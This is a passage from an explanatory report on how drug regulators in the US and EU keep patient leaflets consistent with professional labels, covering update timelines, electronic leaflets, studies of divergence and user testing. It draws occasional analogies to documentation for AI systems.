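| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The FDA notifies the company of the new safety information | Promptly, once the FDA believes the label should include it |
| The company proposes new text or explains in writing why it thinks no change is needed | 30 days |
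| The FDA and the company discuss any disagreement | 30 days, unless the FDA extends the discussions |
| The FDA may order the change | Within 15 days after the discussions end |
| The company submits the text the FDA ordered, or appeals | 15 days to submit, 5 days to appeal |

A company that resisted at every stage could delay its final submission for about 90 days, or longer if the FDA extended the discussions or the company appealed. For most of that time, the agency would already believe that the label was missing something important. Before 2007, though, the FDA mostly had to negotiate, and its main alternative was to threaten to take the drug off the market. An order also suits paired documents better than the company's fast route, because the FDA can specify changes to both the professional label and the Medication Guide in one notification.

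Generic drugs add another delay. A generic must generally have the same label as the original brand, and in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the US Supreme Court accepted that generic manufacturers cannot use the "changes being effected" route to strengthen a warning on their own. They have to wait for the brand's label to change and then copy it, so for a while two patients with the same drug from different manufacturers may have different guides. The same-label rule keeps the texts consistent in the long run, but a generic company that spots a danger first can only report it to the FDA and ask for a change.

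### Labels as structured data

For most of their history, both documents were pages of text, and someone had to read both to check one against the other. Since 2005, the FDA has required companies to submit labels in a format called Structured Product Labeling. A code identifies each section of the file, so a program can find the contraindications or the boxed warning without searching the rest. The National Library of Medicine publishes the files for free on its DailyMed website.

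The Prescribing Information and the Medication Guide normally go into the same file, as separately coded sections under one version number. A program can therefore compare two versions of the file and show, for example, that the warnings changed in April while the Medication Guide stayed the same. A human reviewer can then check whether the guide should have changed too, since many changes to the warnings do not belong in it.

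The format's main limit is that its codes apply to whole sections. Nothing in the file links the sentence about spinal bleeding in section 5 to the matching sentence in the Medication Guide, so if a writer changes the first, the software has no record that the second depends on it. A program can check that the guide has a section on side effects, but not whether that section is correct.

The EU is some way behind. It is building a system of electronic product information (ePI) in a common format. The EMA expects the system to make the texts easier to search and to obtain in different languages, and to connect them with health services' electronic systems. According to the trade article *Roadmap for the Introduction of the Electronic Package Leaflet*, the EMA has drafted a plan to introduce ePI in phases from 2026, with a central EU portal where people can read the texts.

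Such connections could be more useful than the website. If a pharmacy's software reads the current SmPC and leaflet directly, nobody has to retype the new interaction or remember to replace a stored copy. But the connections would also spread errors faster than paper leaflets do, because a wrong dose in a central file would reach every system that reads it.

### Why the paper in the box falls behind

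None of these procedures changes a leaflet that is already in a sealed box. A company starts using a new leaflet some months after it is approved, and older boxes may remain on sale or in bathroom cabinets for another year or two. Regulators do not normally recall a medicine just because its leaflet has changed, so the SmPC a doctor reads online can be current while the patient's paper leaflet is two versions behind.

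This kind of divergence can occur even when every procedure described above works perfectly. The patient can have the wrong text even though the approved SmPC agrees with the approved leaflet and the company has met its deadlines.

The company can get round this problem by printing a code on the box that opens the current version of the leaflet when the patient scans it with a phone. The code never has to change, so a box from 2029 can lead to a text from 2031. But a patient who already has a paper leaflet has no particular reason to scan the code, and the revision date at the end of the leaflet shows that it is out of date only if the patient knows the date of the latest version. Regulators cannot count on the leaflet to tell people already taking the drug about a serious new risk, so they usually also send a warning letter to doctors and publish an alert.

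Pharmacies can also print the leaflet when they hand over the medicine, so that the patient's copy is as current as the pharmacy's file. US rules allow this for Medication Guides by letting manufacturers supply pharmacies with the means to produce the guide instead of printed copies.

### The FDA's plan for a single page

The FDA's 2023 proposal for a one-page document called Patient Medication Information would make more use of this approach. The agency would keep all approved pages in a free public online repository. Pharmacies would have to provide the page every time they dispensed the drug, on paper by default and electronically if the patient asked. A pharmacy that printed each page from the repository would always hand over the current text.

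The plan would also reduce the number of documents that can contradict each other. The FDA describes the current mix of guides, inserts, instructions and pharmacy printouts as sometimes "duplicative, incomplete, conflicting, or difficult to read and understand". The single page would replace the guides and the inserts, and the FDA would stop accepting voluntary inserts. A generic drug would need the same page as the original brand, apart from legally permitted differences. If the original was no longer approved and had never had such a page, the FDA would write a template so that the makers of generics would not each write their own.

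A one-page leaflet is easier to maintain because it contains fewer facts that can go out of date. But the Eliquis Medication Guide already omits the drugs that weaken apixaban, and a writer limited to one page would be under pressure to omit more. The FDA would have to decide which omissions were acceptable for each of thousands of products within five years. Pharmacies would have to pay for much of the printing, a cost the FDA could not estimate.

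The target date of July 2026 has passed with no sign of a final rule, so the current requirements for Medication Guides still apply.

### What the EU reform changes

The EU's reform is further along. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, as EPTRI reports, and most of the new code on medicines will apply from December 2028. The code contains the rules on leaflets, and an accompanying law, Regulation (EU) 2026/2648, follows the same timetable.

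The reform makes electronic leaflets compulsory, as the Spanish medical newspaper Redacción Médica reported in *Europa pone fecha a la obligación del prospecto electrónico para los medicamentos* (2026), but paper also remains the default. Article 63 of the Council of the EU's text requires companies to provide the leaflet both on paper in the box and electronically. A member state may allow electronic leaflets alone, for some or all types of medicine, after consulting patients, health professionals and others with an interest.

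Where a country does this, patients keep the right to a free printed copy on request, and a company may still put paper in the box if it wants to. A company also cannot refuse to supply a country on the grounds that the country insists on paper. Other provisions deal with how the electronic version will work:

- Besides setting the common standards for electronic texts by June 2028, the Commission must set out how to validate the electronic leaflet and what the packaging will tell people about finding it.
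- The EMA must have a system for the electronic texts ready six months before countries have to apply the directive.
- Nobody may use the electronic leaflet to identify, profile or track the people who read it, or to advertise to them.
- The electronic leaflet must be available in English as well as in the national language.
- Antibiotics and similar medicines must have a section on drug resistance at the start of the leaflet. If a country allows electronic leaflets alone, patients must still normally receive that information on a paper card.

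The German news report *EU-Reform für Arzneimittel*, from Unternehmen-Heute, describes the link on the pack as a QR code, but the Council's text leaves the details to the Commission.

In countries that keep the default, patients will have two leaflets for the same medicine. The paper one will show the text from when the company packed the box, and the electronic one should show the current text. They will sometimes differ, and Article 63 has no rule about which one a patient should follow. Patients should follow the electronic version, but they may not know that when the two give different advice. A short standard sentence on the paper leaflet, explaining that the online version may be newer, would be easy to add.

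Countries that drop the paper leaflet will avoid this problem, but their patients will depend on a working phone or a helpful pharmacist. Each country can decide separately for each type of medicine, so the same drug could come with a paper leaflet in one country but not in another.

### The dispute over paper

Drug companies want to phase out paper leaflets. The IATF, a task force of European pharmaceutical trade associations, has called for a central portal within a year of the directive's entry into force, with all its main functions working after two years and every medicine's electronic information in it after four. Until then, the task force would use the websites that national authorities and companies already run. It wants all member states to adopt the same standard and the same portal. Each country's freedom to choose between paper and electronic leaflets allows this but does not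 guarantee it.

The industry's best argument is that electronic leaflets would be more accurate, because they can change on the day the regulator approves new text. The IATF also cites easier access, environmental benefits and fewer shortages. The argument about shortages is that a leaflet in one language ties a box to one country. If a medicine runs out in Portugal, a company can't simply send boxes from Finland with Finnish leaflets inside. Removing the paper would make stocks easier to move, though perhaps less than the companies hope, since the box is also printed in Finnish. The trade associations have an interest in the outcome because their members pay to print and fold the leaflets and have to rework packs when a leaflet changes.

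Consumer and doctors' groups have argued that electronic leaflets should add to paper and not replace it, because some people have no smartphone, cannot use one well or have no connection when they need the information. Many of these people are old, and old people take the most medicines. Paper also reaches patients who did not go looking for it. Someone who feels ill at night after a double dose can find the leaflet in the box, and so can a relative or carer who has never heard of the portal.

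Prescrire, a French journal for health professionals that takes no drug company money, has questioned a French government initiative to replace the paper leaflet with an electronic one. Pharmacies would supply both at first, and later print a copy only for patients who asked. The ministries justified the plan by citing the carbon footprint of medicines, which account for an estimated 20 percent of the French health system's emissions. That figure covers medicines as a whole, including their manufacture, so it does not measure the savings from removing the paper leaflet. Prescrire regards the leaflet as the patient's main source of information about treatment.

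The right to a free printed copy partly answers this objection, but only for patients who know about the right and are willing to use it. Someone who doesn't realise a medicine carries a serious risk is unlikely to ask for a document about it. The right also moves work from the company to the pharmacist, who has to print the copy while other customers wait.

Both sides have a point, because paper reaches nearly everyone but may be out of date, while the electronic text is current but reaches only those who open it. Which problem matters more depends on the product. In a hospital, a nurse usually gives the patient the medicine and the patient may never see the box, so dropping the paper leaflet there would do little harm. The Council's text already lets national authorities waive the leaflet requirements for medicines that are not meant to go directly to the patient. Apixaban is close to the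 opposite case, because patients take it at home for years, many of them are elderly, and stopping it without advice is dangerous. To give those patients current text without relying on their phones, a country could have pharmacies print the leaflet automatically with each prescription, as the FDA's proposal would do for its single page.

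## How often the documents still disagree

A company has to base the patient leaflet on the professional label, and a regulator checks both, but researchers have still found plenty of disagreement between drug documents. Most of their studies compared documents from different manufacturers or countries. Very few compared a leaflet with the label of the same product, which is the comparison that matters most to anyone planning two documents for one AI system.

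Drug documents can disagree in four ways, each with its own cause:

- A leaflet disagrees with its own professional label, because a writer lost or changed something in the rewriting or because the company updated only one of the two.
- Two manufacturers' documents about the same substance disagree, because each company maintains its own text and some are slower or less careful.
- Two countries' documents about the same drug disagree, because the regulators want different content or read the evidence differently.
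- A document disagrees with the evidence, because nobody has revised it. In this case the label and the leaflet can match each other perfectly and both be wrong.

Only a mismatch between a leaflet and its own label is divergence as defined earlier.

### Leaflets checked against their own labels

Little research has checked whether patient leaflets agree with prescriber labels. A literature review for the European Commission (2014), with searches up to March 2013, found 61 relevant studies of leaflets, SmPCs and similar material. Twenty were about the design of leaflets and 15 about whether people could read and understand them. Only three were about whether the information was complete or consistent, and none of those seems to have compared leaflets with their own SmPCs. One covered American leaflets for the blood pressure drug captopril, one covered leaflets for 15 skin medicines, and one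 covered British leaflets alongside American and Australian ones. No published study appears to check the US Medication Guide item by item against the Prescribing Information.

The most direct comparison comes from South Africa, where the law also requires the leaflet to agree with the professional document. In a master's research report, *Comparison of Package Inserts and Patient Information Leaflets*, Aziz (2017) split the professional documents for six best-selling high blood pressure drugs into separate statements and looked for each one in the matching leaflet, accepting any wording. The worst of the six leaflets was for Cozaar Comp, which combines losartan with a diuretic. It had all 15 contraindications but only 11 of the 18 interaction statements (61 percent).

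Some of the seven missing statements were of no use to a patient, such as the percentages by which two cholesterol drugs reduce absorption of the diuretic. But the leaflet also lacked the instruction, which only the patient can follow, to take Cozaar Comp an hour before those drugs. And it lacked a warning that potassium supplements and salt substitutes can raise blood potassium. People buy salt substitutes in the supermarket without asking a doctor, so this warning belongs in a leaflet. The score of 61 percent gives all these gaps equal weight, so it's a poor guide to how dangerous the leaflet is.

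Albassam and Hughes (2020), in *What should patients do if they miss a dose?*, covered far more medicines but only one subject. In April 2018, they searched the SmPCs and leaflets of 1,501 British prescription medicines for words such as "missed" and "forgot". For 783 medicines, neither document had any advice on missed doses. The other 718 divided as follows:

| Where the advice appeared | Medicines | Share |
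|---|---|---|
| Leaflet only | 528 | 73 percent |
| Both documents | 157 | 22 percent |
| SmPC only | 33 | 5 percent |

The 33 medicines with missed-dose advice only in the SmPC look like ordinary divergence, since EU law, which then applied in Britain, lists missed doses among the subjects of the leaflet. The 528 with advice only in the leaflet are odder, because a doctor who wanted to check what patients had been told would have found nothing in the SmPC. The SmPC probably lacked the advice because its template, unlike the leaflet's, has no heading for forgotten doses. Most of the advice, such as taking the missed dose as soon as possible, was too general to do much harm. Still, a company that changes an SmPC has no obvious reason to revisit leaflet advice that didn't come from it.

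Albassam and Hughes did not report whether the two texts agreed in the 157 cases where both had advice. For the 138 medicines with specific instructions, they looked for supporting evidence and found it in the SmPC for only 13.

Leaflets for cancer drugs omit information more often, and the information is more serious. In *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*, Davis, Wagner and colleagues (2023) examined 29 drugs that the EU approved between 2017 and 2019 for 32 uses. For 13 of the 32 (41 percent), the leaflet left out part of the approved use. For example, it might not say that the drug was only for tumours with a particular mutation, or that patients had to take it with another drug.

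Davis and colleagues compared each document with the EMA's assessment report, which sets out the agency's reasoning, rather than with the drug's other documents. But they reported no similar gap in the SmPCs, so most of the 13 leaflets probably also differed from their own labels. The harm is limited because an oncologist will normally know the restriction and choose the drug accordingly. A patient who wonders why a friend with the same cancer got a different drug, though, will not find the answer in the leaflet.

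In a smaller study, *Variations between package inserts regarding gingival overgrowth causing drugs*, Ried and Seifert (2025) compared the German leaflet with the SmPC for 11 substances. Gum overgrowth is a side effect of several drugs for epilepsy, high blood pressure and organ transplants. For five substances they found no difference in content, and for two neither document mentioned the problem. For valproic acid and felodipine, the SmPC had a detail that the leaflet lacked. For nicardipine and nisoldipine, only the leaflet explained that the gums recover when the patient stops the drug.

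One of the five apparent matches is doubtful. The SmPC for ciclosporin, a transplant drug, lists gum overgrowth as a side effect and adds that nifedipine, a heart drug, makes it more frequent. Ried and Seifert note that the leaflets read as if this happened only in patients who also take nifedipine, so a patient on ciclosporin alone could conclude that swollen gums had some other cause. A reviewer using a checklist would still count the texts as matching, because both name the side effect and the other drug.

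These results don't establish an overall rate of divergence, because the samples are small or narrow and each researcher counted something different. They suggest that leaflets omit or blur information more often than they contradict the label outright, though item counts are better at finding omissions than other kinds of disagreement.

### Different manufacturers, same substance

Comparisons between manufacturers are much more common. Gahr, Connemann and colleagues (2021), in *Harmonization of summaries of product characteristics (SmPCs)*, collected 1,426 German SmPCs for 100 of the most prescribed substances. For each substance, they included only products with the same strength, pack size and type of dose, and used the most common version of the text as the reference. For 41 of the 100 substances, at least one SmPC listed a different number of approved uses than the reference. For 65,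 at least one listed a different number of contraindications.

A substance is included in the 65 percent even if only one of its thirty SmPCs differs from the others, so the figure is not the share of labels with errors. For some substances, though, the disagreement was widespread. Of the SmPCs for carvedilol, a heart drug, 71 percent differed from the reference on contraindications, and for lisinopril the longest list had 11 more contraindications than the shortest.

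Patents may explain some of the missing uses, since a generic manufacturer sometimes has to leave out a use that is still protected. But a patent on a use does not justify leaving out a contraindication, and EMA guidance expects generic SmPCs to agree with the original in all other relevant respects. Gahr and colleagues did not assess how much the differences mattered medically. They note that German pharmacists usually substitute a cheaper equivalent, so the doctor may not know which company's product the patient receives, and therefore which SmPC applies.

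Some of the gaps are dangerous. *The Quality and Reliability of Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics* (Drelich, Religioni and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 31 medicines in which more than 60 percent had critical differences between the SmPCs of the original and a generic. One generic SmPC for adrenaline lacked the contraindication for patients with ventricular fibrillation, a lethal heart rhythm. Generic labels for promethazine, an antihistamine, lacked the contraindication for children under two, whose breathing the drug can suppress. If the companies had copied these labels faithfully into their leaflets, checking the leaflets against the labels would not have revealed the omissions.

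Generic manufacturers often have to wait for the original label to change before they can change their own, as they do in the United States for new warnings. Comparing labels on a single day doesn't show whether a company is two weeks behind or has ignored the change for five years. The length of the delay matters more to patients than the number of labels that differ.

Leaflets vary between manufacturers too. Arning and Seifert (2024), in *Insufficient correctness of package inserts for psychotropic drugs in Germany*, read 311 leaflets for 12 psychiatric drugs. Most of the leaflets for citalopram, an antidepressant, told patients not to drive without consulting a doctor. The rest told them to expect no impairment but to watch their own reactions. A patient whose pharmacist switches brands could therefore get different advice about driving on the same drug.

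Even the advice on alcohol differed between tablet strengths of one manufacturer's citalopram. The company probably kept a separate file for each strength and edited them at different times. Competition and patents can't explain a difference within one company's product. Arning and Seifert also found a leaflet that misspelled thioridazine, another psychiatric drug, in its list of interactions, so anyone searching for the correct name would miss the warning.

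Outside Europe, the differences between companies' leaflets can be small compared with what they all leave out. Alzarea, Ishaqui and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic comparison of patient information leaflets*, scored 695 leaflets from Pakistani pharmacies against a list of 31 items. Leaflets from multinational companies averaged 17.4 points and those from local companies 16.5. Both groups missed almost half the items on average, so a patient would hardly notice the difference, though it was statistically significant. Some items, such as how the body absorbs the drug, are more useful to a doctor than to a patient.

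### Different countries, same drug

The largest item-by-item count compares Danish and US labels. *Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information* (Eriksson, Aagaard and colleagues, 2014) examines the professional labels of 40 drugs that the same company sold in both countries. The researchers extracted all 4,003 side effects by hand and compared their names and frequencies.

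| Result | Side effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent in both labels | 1,874 | 47 percent |
| Only in the US label | 1,558 | 39 percent |
| Only in the Danish label | 325 | 8 percent |
| In both, with different frequencies | 246 | 6 percent |

Eriksson and colleagues used a fairly lenient test, counting a side effect as consistent if they could not rule out a match in frequency. Even so, fewer than half met it. The mismatches ranged from flushing to pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs.

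Much of the gap probably reflects how many side effects each country's labels tend to list. Omeprazole and esomeprazole are closely related drugs for stomach acid. For omeprazole, 87 percent of the side effects were consistent. For esomeprazole, only 34 percent were, mostly because the US label listed 100 rare or unquantified side effects that the Danish label did not. The drugs themselves are unlikely to explain so large a difference. *Usability and consistency of harm information in drug product descriptions* shows the same tendency, with a median of 200 harms in the US labels, 114 in the SmPCs and 75 in both.

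Some of the remaining disagreement is due to the documents' age. When Eriksson and colleagues collected them in early 2012, the Danish label for felodipine was a few weeks old and the American one dated from June 2004. They also cite earlier work that found that fewer than half of the contraindications companies had added to US labels had been fully carried over into the German ones. This is more worrying than a difference in the length of two lists, because the companies had already acknowledged the danger in one market.

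### Labels and leaflets that lag behind the evidence

Arning and Seifert tested leaflets against current knowledge by comparing the leaflets' advice on pregnancy with that of Embryotox, a German centre that advises on medicines for pregnant and breastfeeding women. The leaflets for quetiapine, an antipsychotic, told pregnant patients to ask a doctor and stop taking it. Embryotox says doctors can prescribe quetiapine during pregnancy and names no better alternative. It also considers sertraline the drug of choice for depression in pregnancy, but the sertraline leaflets tended to advise stopping it.

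Arning and Seifert suspect that companies write these passages mainly to protect themselves legally. This caution can harm patients, since a woman who stops taking an antipsychotic because of the leaflet may become seriously ill. The lists of interactions also named 55 drugs that were hardly prescribed in Germany any more or no longer authorised, and each one makes the relevant warnings harder to find.

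Frequencies can be just as unreliable. Ried and Seifert multiplied the rates in German leaflets by the number of patients on each drug. This gave about 7,500 expected cases of gum overgrowth a year from valproic acid and 57 from phenytoin, although phenytoin is the drug usually associated with the problem. Valproic acid has many more users, but that explains only part of the gap. Its leaflets also give a single frequency for several kinds of gum disease. Unless the usual view of these two drugs is badly wrong, leaflet frequencies should not be used for this kind of estimate.

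Sometimes the documents omit doubts that regulators already have. Davis and colleagues found that the EMA's assessors had questioned the reliability or relevance of the evidence of benefit for 31 of the 32 cancer uses, but these doubts rarely reached the SmPC or the leaflet. In one main trial, atezolizumab (Tecentriq) failed to extend survival compared with chemotherapy in advanced cancer of the urinary tract, and the assessors could not agree on whether to approve it for that cancer. Neither document conveyed their doubts, so the two were consistent on this point but both gave too favourable an impression. The leaflet told patients that the drug "helps your immune system to fight your cancer".

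### Copies outside the regulator's control

American pharmacy printouts had no approved source text, so each publisher wrote its own and nobody was responsible for making the versions agree. In the 2008 round of the FDA's pharmacy studies, run by Carole Kimberlin and Almut Winterstein, nearly every patient received a printout, but a substantial share of the material still fell short of the minimum criteria for usefulness. The graders judged usefulness, so the shortfall does not measure how often the printouts disagreed with the Prescribing Information.

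Prescribing software creates a similar problem on the doctor's side. Many doctors see a drug's interactions as alerts on a screen and seldom open the full label. Typically, a database company reads the label and turns its warnings into entries the software can use. When the label changes, the company has to notice, edit the entry and release an update, and the clinic has to install it. Until then, the doctor may work from an old warning while the patient holds a current leaflet.

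Even finding the current text can be difficult. Gahr and colleagues looked for 1,486 SmPCs in the German authorities' database and two commercial directories, then wrote to the manufacturers for the missing ones, but never obtained 60 of them. A database company would have the same difficulty, and would have to track thousands more products indefinitely.

### Which safeguards seem to work

A compulsory list of contents appears to reduce omissions. Cozaar Comp's leaflet kept every contraindication, the part a regulator is most likely to check line by line, though writers might have kept them anyway because they are short and alarming. In *Package leaflets of the most consumed medicines in Portugal*, almost all the leaflets described side effects, which was compulsory, but only about half gave their frequency, which was optional. A list only ensures that the subject appears, however. All the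 cancer leaflets had a section on what the drug was for, but 41 percent of them left out part of that information. A rule that named the restrictions to include, such as the mutation or the companion drug, would probably have prevented more of these omissions than a rule that named only the heading.

Rewriting evidence for the public can introduce mistakes even when the writers and reviewers are skilled and have full access to it. The EMA's own medical writers draft its public plain-language summary of each medicine, and its assessors and patient representatives review the draft. Davis and colleagues found seven of these summaries inconsistent with the assessment report on the drug's benefits, compared with one SmPC. The summary for rucaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, gave a response rate of 65 percent, which came from a subgroup that the researchers had defined after the trial. The rate in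 the main group was 54 percent.

Ried and Seifert suggest that the readability check on a leaflet should also confirm that the rewording has not changed the content. This is sensible because user testing shows whether people can find and understand a sentence, but not whether the sentence is correct.

The German SmPCs suggest that a rule requiring documents to agree does little unless somebody regularly compares them. But they provide almost no evidence about leaflets. The 47 percent figure from Denmark and the United States doesn't either, since all 40 American labels could have matched their own patient documents exactly. Similarly, comparing the user documents of two companies that sell recruitment software would not show whether either one matched its own deployer document. Someone would have to compare both documents for one product statement by statement, as Aziz did, and preferably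 mark which omissions could hurt somebody.

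## What patients find and understand in the leaflet

Patients may be unable to find the right paragraph in a leaflet, or may misread it, even when the leaflet agrees with the professional label in every detail. Article 59(3) of the EU's 2001 directive therefore requires companies to consult people like the intended patients to make sure that the leaflet is "legible, clear and easy to use". The article does not specify a method. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one in detail, called user testing, and allows others if the company can justify them.

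### How a user test works

A user test is a series of one-to-one interviews of up to 45 minutes each. The Commission suggests this procedure:

1. The company lists the facts that patients most need and writes 12 to 15 questions about them, along with the answers it expects. The questions must cover the medicine's critical safety issues, and the Commission forbids trivial ones that would guarantee a pass.
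2. The company recruits people who can imagine needing the medicine, or carers if someone else will give it to the patient. They should include people of different ages, people who don't normally take medicines, and some who find written information difficult. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists cannot take part.
3. An interviewer tries out the questions on three to six people.
4. In the main test, each participant gets a full-colour copy of the leaflet as it will appear in the box. The interviewer asks the questions aloud, in random order. The participant has to find the passage and explain it in their own words, while the interviewer notes where people get lost.
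5. The writer revises the passages that caused trouble, and the interviewer tests the new version on new people. This continues until a group of 10 gives satisfactory results.
6. Another 10 people test the same version, and the company counts the results for all 20.

For Eliquis, a question might be: "You feel well and want a week's break from your tablets. What should you do?" The wording must differ from the leaflet's, or participants could answer by matching words. A participant who finds the paragraph on stopping treatment but thinks a week off is harmless has found the information without understanding it. If several people look for the answer under side effects, the writer might move the paragraph or change a heading.

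The company sends the regulator the questions, the answers and each version of the leaflet it tested. The regulator can then see what went wrong and what the writer did about it.

### The pass mark

For each question, at least 90 percent of participants must find the information, and at least 90 percent of those must show that they understand it. In a test with 20 participants, this means 18 must find it. Ninety percent of 18 is 16.2, which the Commission rounds down to require 16 correct answers.

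A good result on one question cannot make up for a bad result on another. But the 16 participants who answer correctly need not be the same for each question. With 15 questions and four wrong answers to each, there would be 60 wrong answers, or three per participant if they were spread evenly. A leaflet could therefore pass even if none of the 20 participants answered every question correctly.

Twenty is also a small sample. If only 70 percent of patients could answer a question, a random group of 20 would still give at least 16 correct answers about one time in four. The Commission calls user testing a development tool, and the testing is better at finding faults in a leaflet than at proving that most patients will understand it.

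The pass mark is the same for a question about storage as for one about a deadly interaction. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of drug information that regulators had required or endorsed. One of these studies shows how good scores can hide a serious failure. It tested a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, on 710 people. While 98.2 percent understood that they should give the first dose and 90.3 percent that they should call the emergency services immediately, only 81.1 percent got the whole sequence of checking, treating and calling right.

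### What the test leaves out

Companies do not have to test every version of a leaflet with patients. They can often rely on a test of a similar leaflet, and they normally test only one language version. The Commission expects a careful translation to be as readable as the tested version, but nobody checks this with Finnish or Portuguese readers. After approval, only significant changes require a new consultation with patients. A leaflet with ten years of small amendments could therefore contain a lot of text that no patient has tested.

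Participants in a user test also read the leaflet because an interviewer is sitting opposite them. *Opportunities for Improving Patient and Provider Engagement About Medication Information* (2025), from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which supports the FDA's work, draws on a poll of 2,063 American adults and discussions with 30 patients and 20 health professionals. In the poll, 58 percent said they typically read the information that comes with a prescription. More than half of the 30 patients said they did not read all of it, and some threw it away at once.

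People also overestimate how much they understand. In the poll, 78 percent said it was easy to find and understand the important information, but only 36 percent said the information on drug interactions was clear. Patients in the focus groups rated their own understanding at 4 out of 5, while professionals rated their patients' understanding at 2.55. When the moderator asked the patients to look up facts about their own medicines, many missed important details. One discovered that a food they had been eating was on the list of foods to avoid.

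These groups were small, the poll did not use a random sample, and the material included pharmacy printouts as well as approved leaflets. But *Factors that Facilitate and Hinder the Comprehension of Patient Information Leaflets (PILs)* found the same overconfidence in several of the 51 studies it reviewed (Medina-Córdoba, Cadavid et al., 2021). A company that only asked people whether its leaflet was clear would therefore get too favourable an answer. User testing avoids this problem by having people explain what they have read.

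User testing also doesn't show whether people will act on the leaflet. A participant who knows in an interview what to do about a missed tablet may do something else at home. *How best to use and evaluate Patient Information Leaflets* (Sustersic, Gauchet and colleagues, 2016) combined 24 earlier reviews of written information for patients and concluded that leaflets improve knowledge and satisfaction, and help people with acute illnesses follow their treatment in the short term. For chronic illnesses, the effect on behaviour varied. One of the reviews, on contraception, found that written material improved women's knowledge but did not change what they intended to do after missing a pill.

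Evidence of an effect on safety is weaker still. Yang and colleagues found no study that directly showed fewer medication errors, hospital stays or deaths. Better leaflets may well prevent some harm, but few researchers have looked for this effect, and serious errors are so rare that only a very large study could detect a difference.

### How leaflets perform

Patients often fail at the first step, finding the information. Yang and colleagues report a study of three EU-compliant leaflets in which people found only 75 percent of the topics but understood about 90 percent of what they found. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of roughly 68 percent, well below the 81 percent that the pass mark implies. Redesigning the leaflets helped people find more information, find it faster and understand it better.

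The Commission's own leaflet design did badly in another comparison in the same review. Groups of 20 people answered questions on 15 key points. With the Commission's design, at least 16 of the 20 answered correctly on only 3 points, compared with 8 points for a version by information designers. Even the designers' version would fail a user test, which suggests that an ordinary draft needs a lot of revision.

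A Swedish evaluation of 30 leaflets found that the information was generally sound, but that readers, especially older ones, had a poor understanding of contraindications and interactions. These two subjects are also among those that companies most need to keep consistent with the professional label.

American Medication Guides cover serious risks, yet they have scored poorly too. In 2006, Michael Wolf and colleagues judged them too difficult for many patients with limited literacy. Their 2012 study, which Yang and colleagues include in their review, put the reading level of 185 guides at grade 10 to 11, roughly that of a 16-year-old at school. The 449 patients who took part answered only 52.7 percent of the questions correctly.

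European leaflets can be even harder to read by the usual formulas. *Readability Analysis of the Package Leaflets for Biological Medicines* covers 36 EU leaflets for medicines made from living cells or organisms. It applies the SMOG formula, which uses the number of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The section on side effects averaged 20.3 years in 2007 and 20.9 in 2013, about enough for a doctorate. Such formulas are crude, because they count a word like "haemoglobin" as difficult even if the next sentence explains it, and they ignore layout. A company could lower its score by using shorter words and still have a leaflet in which patients can't find the contraindications.

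Patients can understand leaflets well, however. *An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding* describes how writers developed US patient inserts for 17 products by repeatedly testing drafts with readers. Across 1,197 participants, average comprehension was at least 86 percent for every product and every group. For a melanoma drug, the 22 people with low health literacy averaged 86 percent and the 38 others 95 percent. These scores are not directly comparable with Wolf's because the questions and drugs were different, but they are enough higher to suggest that testing and rewriting help.

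### What readers take "common" to mean

Readers take the EU's everyday frequency words to mean much higher chances than the official scale assigns them. In one experiment described by Yang and colleagues, 120 patients on statins, which lower cholesterol, estimated the chance of side effects. Estimates averaged 34.2 percent for the word "common" and 8.1 percent for its numerical equivalent. The official scale uses "common" for chances up to just under 10 percent.

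When a risk was described as "rare", people estimated it at 18 percent on average, although the word officially means less than 0.1 percent. When they were given the number instead, their estimate was much closer but still too high, at 2.1 percent, so people also find it hard to judge very small risks from figures.

These patients were not unusual. In a survey of 1,003 English adults, 81.2 percent thought that a "common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 person in 10. That is a reasonable reading of the word in ordinary English. The regulators made the mistake of giving an everyday word a technical meaning and then using it in a document for people who had no reason to know that meaning.

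EU leaflets print the number next to the word, but this only partly solves the problem. In a trial with 339 people, adding the word to the number raised their estimates for every side effect of paclitaxel, a cancer drug. The increase was clear for four of the side effects. Leaving out the word would be simpler and, on this evidence, more accurate.

This makes it harder to judge whether two documents agree. The Eliquis leaflet uses the same word, "common", as the SmPC, so a reviewer comparing the texts will find a match. But a doctor who knows the scale will take it to mean a risk below 10 percent, while the patient may imagine one in three. Similarly, a store manager who reads that recruitment software "rarely" misjudges applicants would have to guess how often that is, even if the deployer document used the same word and defined it in a footnote.

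The wording can change how people feel. In a double-blind trial that used a placebo, 54.5 percent of those who read the standard wording about side effects blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2 percent of those who read a more positive version that emphasised the people who are not affected. This is the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm causes a symptom or changes how it feels. Leaving out the risks would not solve this, but overstating them also does harm.

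### Symptoms the drug did not cause

Even an exact percentage can mislead if the leaflet gives nothing to compare it with. Some people in drug trials would have had headaches or felt tired without the drug, but the leaflet may still list these symptoms as side effects. To tell how many cases the drug caused, a patient has to subtract the rate among people who did not take it.

Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues (2018) tested whether readers understand this in *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*. They invented a drug called Suffia and gave it real side-effect rates from research on beta-blockers, a type of heart drug. They then randomly assigned 397 people in an online survey to one of four leaflets. The standard leaflet gave only the usual words and ranges for people taking the drug. The other three gave numbers for people with and without the drug,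 and stated the number of extra cases. One presented the numbers in a table, one in a table with reading instructions, and one in sentences.

Participants then had to say how many people out of 100 would get each symptom because of the drug. The table shows the share who answered correctly.

| Symptom | Cases per 100 with / without the drug | Correct answer | Standard leaflet | Table | Table with instructions | Sentences |
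|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood sugar | 16 / 13 | 3 | 2.8% | 55.0% | 69.5% | 81.9% |
| Slow heart rate | 5 / 2 | 3 | 1.9% | 55.0% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Anaemia | 4 / 4 | 0 | 1.9% | 57.1% | 70.5% | 23.8% |
| Depression | 9 / 12 | 0 | 1.9% | 29.7% | 43.2% | 21.0% |

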